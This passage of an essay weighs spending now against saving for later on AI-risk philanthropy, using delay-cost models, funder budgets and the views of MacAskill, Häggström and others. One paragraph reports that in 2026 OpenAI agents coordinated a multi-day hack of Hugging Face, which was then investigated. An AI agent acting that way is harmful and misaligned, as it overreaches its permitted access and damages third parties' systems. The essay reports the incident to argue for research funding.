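MacAskill's base-rate argument also holds in a weaker form. At most one period in 100 can have 100 times the average influence. A donor with no other evidence should therefore give the present at most a 1% chance of being that influential compared with the other times their money could reach. Raising that to 5% requires evidence that is about five times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. This is far weaker evidence than MacAskill demanded when he compared the present with the whole of history.

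## What follows for spending on AI risk

People who make the hinge wager today mostly have advanced AI in mind, and AI changes what savings are worth. If misaligned AI causes an existential catastrophe, savings will be useless. If a small group uses AI to lock in its values, other people may have no influence left to buy. If the transition goes well, the world may be so rich that it hardly needs donors' help. Before then, however, savings could grow very fast if invested in AI companies, because the progress that brings the transition closer also makes those companies more valuable.

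Donors who worry about AI are therefore more often choosing between this year and a few years from now than between this century and a later one. The argument for saving over centuries gets weaker but does not disappear. In the earlier example, a fund grew 17,000-fold in 200 years. If there is a 90% chance that AI makes the fund useless in that time, the expected multiple is still 1,700. But the fund's share of the world economy grew only sevenfold, and the same 90% chance reduces the expected multiple for that share to 0.7. A donor whose influence depends on their share of the world's wealth should save past the arrival of advanced AI only if there is at least a one in seven chance that the money will still be useful afterwards.

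### What a delay costs

Suppose the opportunity to influence AI has a 10% chance of closing each year, after which money does no good, and savings return 5% a year. A dollar saved for a year becomes $1.05 but has only a 90% chance of being useful, so its expected value is 94.5 cents. Waiting is better only if a dollar spent next year will do at least 5.8% more good than a dollar spent now. If the yearly chance of closing is c and the return is r, the good done per dollar must grow by a factor of 1/[(1 + r)(1 − c)] for each year of delay. The table shows how much more good later spending must do per dollar at a return of 5%.

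| Yearly chance that the opportunity closes | After 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.3% | 0.8% | 1.3% |
| 10% | 5.8% | 18% | 33% |
| 20% | 19% | 69% | 139% |
| 30% | 36% | 152% | 366% |

These hurdles are lower than people who expect AI soon might guess. Even with a 50% chance that the opportunity closes within ten years, a one-year delay is worthwhile if it makes the work just over 2% more effective. Better research tools might easily achieve that. If the chance of closing is 30% a year, however, a donor who waits five years needs the work to become more than four times as effective.

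The improvement has to be in what the donor's own dollar achieves, which also depends on how much others give. *AI safety funder bulletin*, a regularly updated table, has figures for nine funders that together gave about $540 million in 2025 and expect to give about $1.8 billion in 2026. If the good an extra dollar does is inversely proportional to the total, a dollar given in 2025 did more than three times as much good as one given in 2026. The difference is probably smaller, since the field has also grown and can use more money. Still, a donor who foresaw the increase had a much stronger reason to give early than the 5.8% hurdle suggests.

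The opportunity may also close only partly. In the example with a 10% yearly chance, if a dollar keeps about half its usefulness after the opportunity closes, waiting a year loses almost nothing. Money could remain that useful if a good transition left important problems that it could still help to solve. MacAskill's estimate that two-thirds of the variance in the future's value will remain after this century makes this more plausible. But a fixed sum may still buy little influence, because everyone else may be far richer by then.

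AI shares could raise the return well above 5%. In 2025 MacAskill wrote that if transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to remake the economy, arrives within ten years, holdings in AI companies may grow tenfold or more in value. Donors would make these gains in the scenario where many of them think money matters most.

Suppose a donor who holds AI shares could spend the money today or wait three years. They see a 30% chance that AI advances quickly, in which case the shares triple and each dollar does 10 units of good, and a 70% chance that it advances slowly, in which case the shares halve and each dollar does 1 unit. If a dollar spent today does as much good in each future as a dollar spent later, spending today is worth 3.7 units in expectation for each dollar of shares. Holding the shares is worth 9.35 units, but only if the donor can always sell them and use the money before the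 opportunity closes. If they manage this in only a third of the futures where AI advances quickly, holding is worth 3.35 units, and spending today is better. Since researchers need time to turn money into results, a donor who waits for the share price to peak may well be too late.

### The wager on an early arrival

Donors who have decided to spend on AI risk face a smaller version of the hinge wager. They can plan for very capable AI to arrive within a few years, even if they think it will probably take longer, because their work may matter more if AI arrives early. In that case, fewer people will have worked on the problem and governments will have had less time to prepare.

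Suppose a donor sees a 20% chance that such AI arrives in three years and an 80% chance that it takes fifteen. By the time it arrives, donors will have spent $5 billion on safety in the first case and $50 billion in the second. If the good an extra dollar does is again inversely proportional to the total, a dollar does ten times as much good in the early case. A project that helps only if AI comes early is then worth 0.2 × 10 = 2 units, while one that helps only if it comes late is worth 0.8 × 1 = 0.8. The donor should plan for an early arrival if they think its probability is above about 9%.

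Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) describes how the funder, formerly called Open Philanthropy, has partly made this bet. Claire Zabel launched a team there in 2025 to figure out what to do if transformative AI arrives within the next few years. Its other AI teams work by theme and hedge across different arrival dates.

But people can get less done in three years than in fifteen. If a dollar spent on the early case achieves only a quarter as much as the calculation assumed, the project is worth 0.5 units instead of 2. The donor should then plan for the later date unless their credence in an early arrival is above about 29%. Much useful work is slow. MacAskill pointed out that fundraising and recruitment typically take years to produce results, so they are less valuable when AI is expected soon.

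Toby Ord has given a different reason for working later. He imagined someone who spends a decade trying to make self-improving AI safe. She might then learn that AI was not the greatest danger, that she had worked on the wrong part of it, or that mainstream researchers would have solved the problem anyway. Waiting would have made such bad luck less likely. In 2020, Buck Shlegeris similarly saw a strong case that people could do more useful work on AI risk when advanced AI was closer, and that until then they should put more effort into building a field that could do good research in the final years before it arrived. He distinguished this from saving for no particular purpose, perhaps for billions of years.

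Shlegeris's argument favours direct research much more now than it did in 2020, because researchers can now study dangerous behaviour in real systems. In 2026, for example, OpenAI agents coordinated a hack of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, that lasted several days. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety laboratory, helped conduct an independent investigation, according to Coefficient Giving. Researchers may still learn more from later systems, but they no longer have to guess what capable agents will be like, as they did in 2020.

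Donors can avoid much of the dispute by choosing work that helps whether AI comes early or late. Suppose a project does 60% as much good as the specialised early project if AI comes early, and 80% as much as the specialised late project if it comes late. Even if having less time cuts what can be achieved in the early case to a quarter, this project is worth 0.94 units, compared with 0.5 for the early project and 0.8 for the late one. The head of AI safety and biosecurity grants at Coefficient Giving thinks that most of its work is worth doing even if AI takes longer to arrive.

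If the full ten-fold advantage holds, the specialised early project is still slightly better, at 2 units against 1.84. The order of projects also matters, because donors who start with the early project can turn to slower work if AI has not arrived after three years, whereas donors who start with a fifteen-year project may never finish it. This is Delaney's argument about false alarms. It is more convincing over three years than over a thousand, provided the early project does not use up money or trust that the later work needs.

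### Häggström and MacAskill on urgency

Olle Häggström, a mathematical statistician, argues that the base-rate argument should not stop people from acting urgently. In his chapter of *Essays on Longtermism* (2025), he concludes that even a very low prior for the hinge hypothesis is not decisive, because the evidence for the hypothesis is so strong. Humanity only recently went into space for the first time and may soon build its first advanced AI. He reasons that both events are quite likely to happen near the hinge, so living close to them is strong evidence that the hinge is near. He adds that philosophers have not settled even the basics of how to reason from one's own place in history, which limits how far people can rely on the base-rate argument.

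Shlegeris made a related point in 2020. If humanity has a vast future, the most surprising thing about people alive today is how early they live. If about a tenth of everyone who has ever lived is alive now, being in the most influential century is only about ten times as surprising as being among the first 100 billion people. Anyone who already believes they are that early therefore needs much less further evidence to believe they live in the most influential century. MacAskill agreed in reply that people's apparent position in time justifies a very large move away from the prior, though he still did not want to build it into the prior.

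This argument makes it more plausible that the hinge falls near the present, but a donor cannot use it to choose which year to spend in. Advanced AI could be three years away or forty, and both would be equally close on the scale of a million-year history. To choose between years, donors need evidence about AI itself. Häggström's sense of urgency has grown with such evidence. He recounts on his Substack, *Crunch Time for Humanity*, that he used to think the AI transition was most likely at least decades away. From about 2019 he came to expect it sooner, and in early 2023, after getting to know Daniel Kokotajlo, then at OpenAI, he began to take seriously the possibility that it was only years away. By May 2025, in *AI är mänsklighetens största ödesfråga* ("AI is humanity's most fateful question"; Häggström, 2025), he described how people handle the development of AI as the largest and most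 urgent of the great questions facing humanity, ahead of climate change.

MacAskill has moved in the same direction, though he started out more sceptical. 80,000 Hours' *The emerging school of patient longtermism* lists his argument against the hinge hypothesis among the most prominent reasons to think our main task today is to prepare for a more important time. He still thought the hypothesis unlikely in 2022.

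In 2025 he urged effective altruists to treat a good transition to artificial general intelligence (AGI) as one of the movement's main missions. He wanted some people to work on neglected problems such as the welfare of AI systems, AI-driven persuasion, the concentration of power, and who should govern space, while others continued with global health, animal welfare and AI safety. He suggested that perhaps 15% of the movement should work mainly on causes outside its traditional list, rising to 30% or more over time.

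Forethought's *Better Futures* estimates that humanity has a more than 80% chance of surviving this century, but that a surviving civilisation would be less than 10% as good as it feasibly could be. On those figures, there is much more room to improve the future than to make survival more likely. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* similarly concludes that people who care equally about all times should, as well as reducing extinction risk, try to influence the values, institutions and distribution of power that might become locked in during the coming century.

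None of this requires the hinge hypothesis to be true, and MacAskill's advice still includes part of his earlier case for patience. He noted that many of the new causes lack the organisations and fellowships people need to start working on them. He expects that, for a while, a few people will build those institutions or do early research while most pursue other careers and plan to switch later. Delaying work in this way is a kind of saving, but over a few years instead of centuries.

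MacAskill's reason for waiting has also changed. The earlier case for saving was that later generations would know more, after a long period of growth in moral and scientific knowledge. He now expects AI to produce many new ideas and arguments within a few years, and worries that people will be too slow to change their plans in response. A donor who wants to benefit from that knowledge should keep some money uncommitted during the AI transition, but doesn't need to save it for later generations.

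### What large funders spend and hold back

Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. It expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, including $352 million in August alone, more than in all of 2025. More than half of the grants above $20 million that it has ever made to reduce global catastrophic risks date from 2026. The largest AI safety grant is $160 million to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving.

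The funder gives two main reasons for speeding up. First, many experts now think transformative AI may come sooner than they had expected. The head of its AI grantmaking has come to agree, citing rapid progress in AI's abilities, the rise of coding agents, and the growth of AI companies' revenue and daily use of the technology. Second, it expects a wave of new donations. Organisations need time to hire and plan, so it would rather fund them now so that they are ready to use that money well. It therefore considers resources received today more valuable than resources received in two years.

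Some of the money will still reach projects slowly. A grant of more than $70 million to Redwood Research covers two years, and one of $68 million to Epoch AI, which tracks progress in AI, covers three. The donor gives up control of the money when the grant is made, but the recipient spends much of it in later years, so annual commitments overstate how much work happens in the same year.

Other funders are also expanding. The table uses figures from *AI safety funder bulletin*, whose 2025 total for Coefficient Giving is somewhat higher than the organisation's own figure.

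| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Full-time staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion | 70 |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million | 13 |
| OpenAI Foundation | None | $250 million | 2 |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million | 8 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million | 8 |

Macroscopic, where Delaney works, expects to more than triple its giving. The OpenAI Foundation's plans would require each staff member to give away about $125 million in a year, compared with about $14 million at Coefficient Giving.

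Coefficient Giving's spending on AI risk is limited mainly by a shortage of staff, not by a plan to save for a more pivotal time later. It also turns down many good proposals to concentrate on its most important bets. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* explains that the fastest way to give money away is not always the best. As Coefficient Giving's staff came to expect AI sooner, they spent more time looking for people to fill gaps for which they had received no good applications. This takes far more staff time per dollar than judging applications, and they had to close an open call for proposals to make time for it.

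Founders Pledge's Patient Philanthropy Fund deliberately holds money back. In January 2020, *Long-term investment fund at Founders Pledge (2020)* proposed such a fund, which would invest donations for what could be centuries or millennia and make a grant only when there was a strong case that it beat investing. Work by Trammell and MacAskill largely prompted the proposal. The fund opened in late 2021 with $1 million, according to *Announcing the Patient Philanthropy Fund*, and now holds about $3 million. Founders Pledge describes it as "an emergency fund for humanity" and keeps the money in a low-cost global stock index fund. It plans to turn the Patient Philanthropy Fund into an independent charity after ten years or once it reaches $100 million.

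Founders Pledge does not expect every donor to wait. It also runs a Global Catastrophic Risks Fund, which it describes as using capital now against threats that already exist. Both funds aim to reduce large risks to humanity, so a donor can divide money between them.

The patient fund is tiny compared with the money now going to AI. In August 2026 alone, Coefficient Giving committed more than 100 times what the fund holds. The combined budget of everyone who shares a donor's aims is what matters, so the fund does not need to spend just because AI is urgent. If the large funders are already spending as fast as they usefully can, a few million dollars in reserve may do more good than the same sum added to this year's grants.

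### How quickly the field can use more money

A shortage of grantmakers changes which grants are worth making. An extra $10 million may do a lot of good at a strong organisation that already has a plan, but very little if divided among projects that nobody has had time to assess. Coefficient Giving has tried to ease the shortage by requiring only one person besides the main investigator to actively approve a typical grant. It approved an initial $10 million for the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman 12 days after their first conversation. He is setting up an institute to encourage top mathematicians to work on AI safety.

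Small early grants can help the field absorb larger ones later. *Regranting in 2026 (2026)*, from the funding platform Manifund, describes how four Manifund grantmakers gave $143,000 in August 2023 to start Timaeus, an AI safety research group. Timaeus grew and later merged with Resolution, which then received a $160 million grant. Manifund calculates that if the original grant had been an investment, it would have grown 53-fold to $7.6 million. Invested at 5% a year, the same money would have grown to about $166,000.

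Manifund picked this example because it succeeded, and what a large funder will pay for an organisation does not measure the good it does. Even so, $7.6 million is more than the $5.2 million Manifund has spent on the whole programme. Judged by what a large funder will pay, the programme would have produced more than it spent even if every other grant had achieved nothing. Spending on new organisations can compound much faster than savings, at least in a field growing as quickly as AI safety has since 2023.

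### The case for reserves

The best reason to keep a large reserve is that money may soon buy much more work. At present, a donor who wants more research has to find people to do it. MacAskill expects that once AI can fill a role, an organisation will be able to buy as much AI labour in that role as it can afford, without recruiting anyone or losing quality. The rise of coding agents is an early sign of this.

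If AI makes a dollar of safety research three times as productive within three years, waiting is worthwhile even with a 30% chance each year that the opportunity closes. Later work would be 200% better, which is above the 152% hurdle in the table. But someone still has to choose the research questions, check the results and persuade AI companies to use them. A donor who saved everything might be able to buy a great deal of AI labour but have no trustworthy organisation to direct it. It therefore makes sense to fund people and institutions now and keep some money for computing power and AI labour later.

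Better-than-human AI might also arrive later than people now expect. In 2025 MacAskill thought there was a reasonable chance that it would not arrive within ten years, even after investment had grown as much as it could. The yearly chance of its arrival would then fall sharply, and the wait might be long. Donors who had spent everything preparing for an early arrival would have no money left to spend during that wait.

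Trammell's model with logarithmic returns gives a rough idea of how much to spend now and how much to save. If the opportunity has a 10% chance of closing each year and is equally influential while it lasts, donors should spend 10% of their common fund this year. If the yearly chance falls to 1% after ten years, they should spend about 2.4%. If the next ten years are also ten times as influential as the years after them, donors should set aside about 65% of today's fund for the decade, including 10% to spend this year. A group that spent $1.8 billion this year would be following this last plan if it had $18 billion in total.

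These figures leave room for large budgets now but don't justify trying to spend everything. They also depend on where future donations will come from. MacAskill expects hundreds of people who own shares in AI companies to have billions of dollars in total to give. If so, existing donors have less need to save for the last years before AGI, when money may be plentiful. But those fortunes could shrink together if AI shares fell, and some of the shareholders may be reluctant to fund work that could harm the companies that made them rich. A reserve held in other assets by people with no stake in those companies would be most useful for filling the resulting funding gaps.

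A reserve for AI also has to be ready for use at short notice. Founders Pledge makes one small grant a year from its patient fund, partly to stay in practice at grantmaking. The first two grants were $2,000 and $2,600, and the largest so far went to METR in 2025. To use $1 million in an emergency, the fund's managers would have to make a grant nearly 200 times as large as the one to METR, perhaps within weeks.
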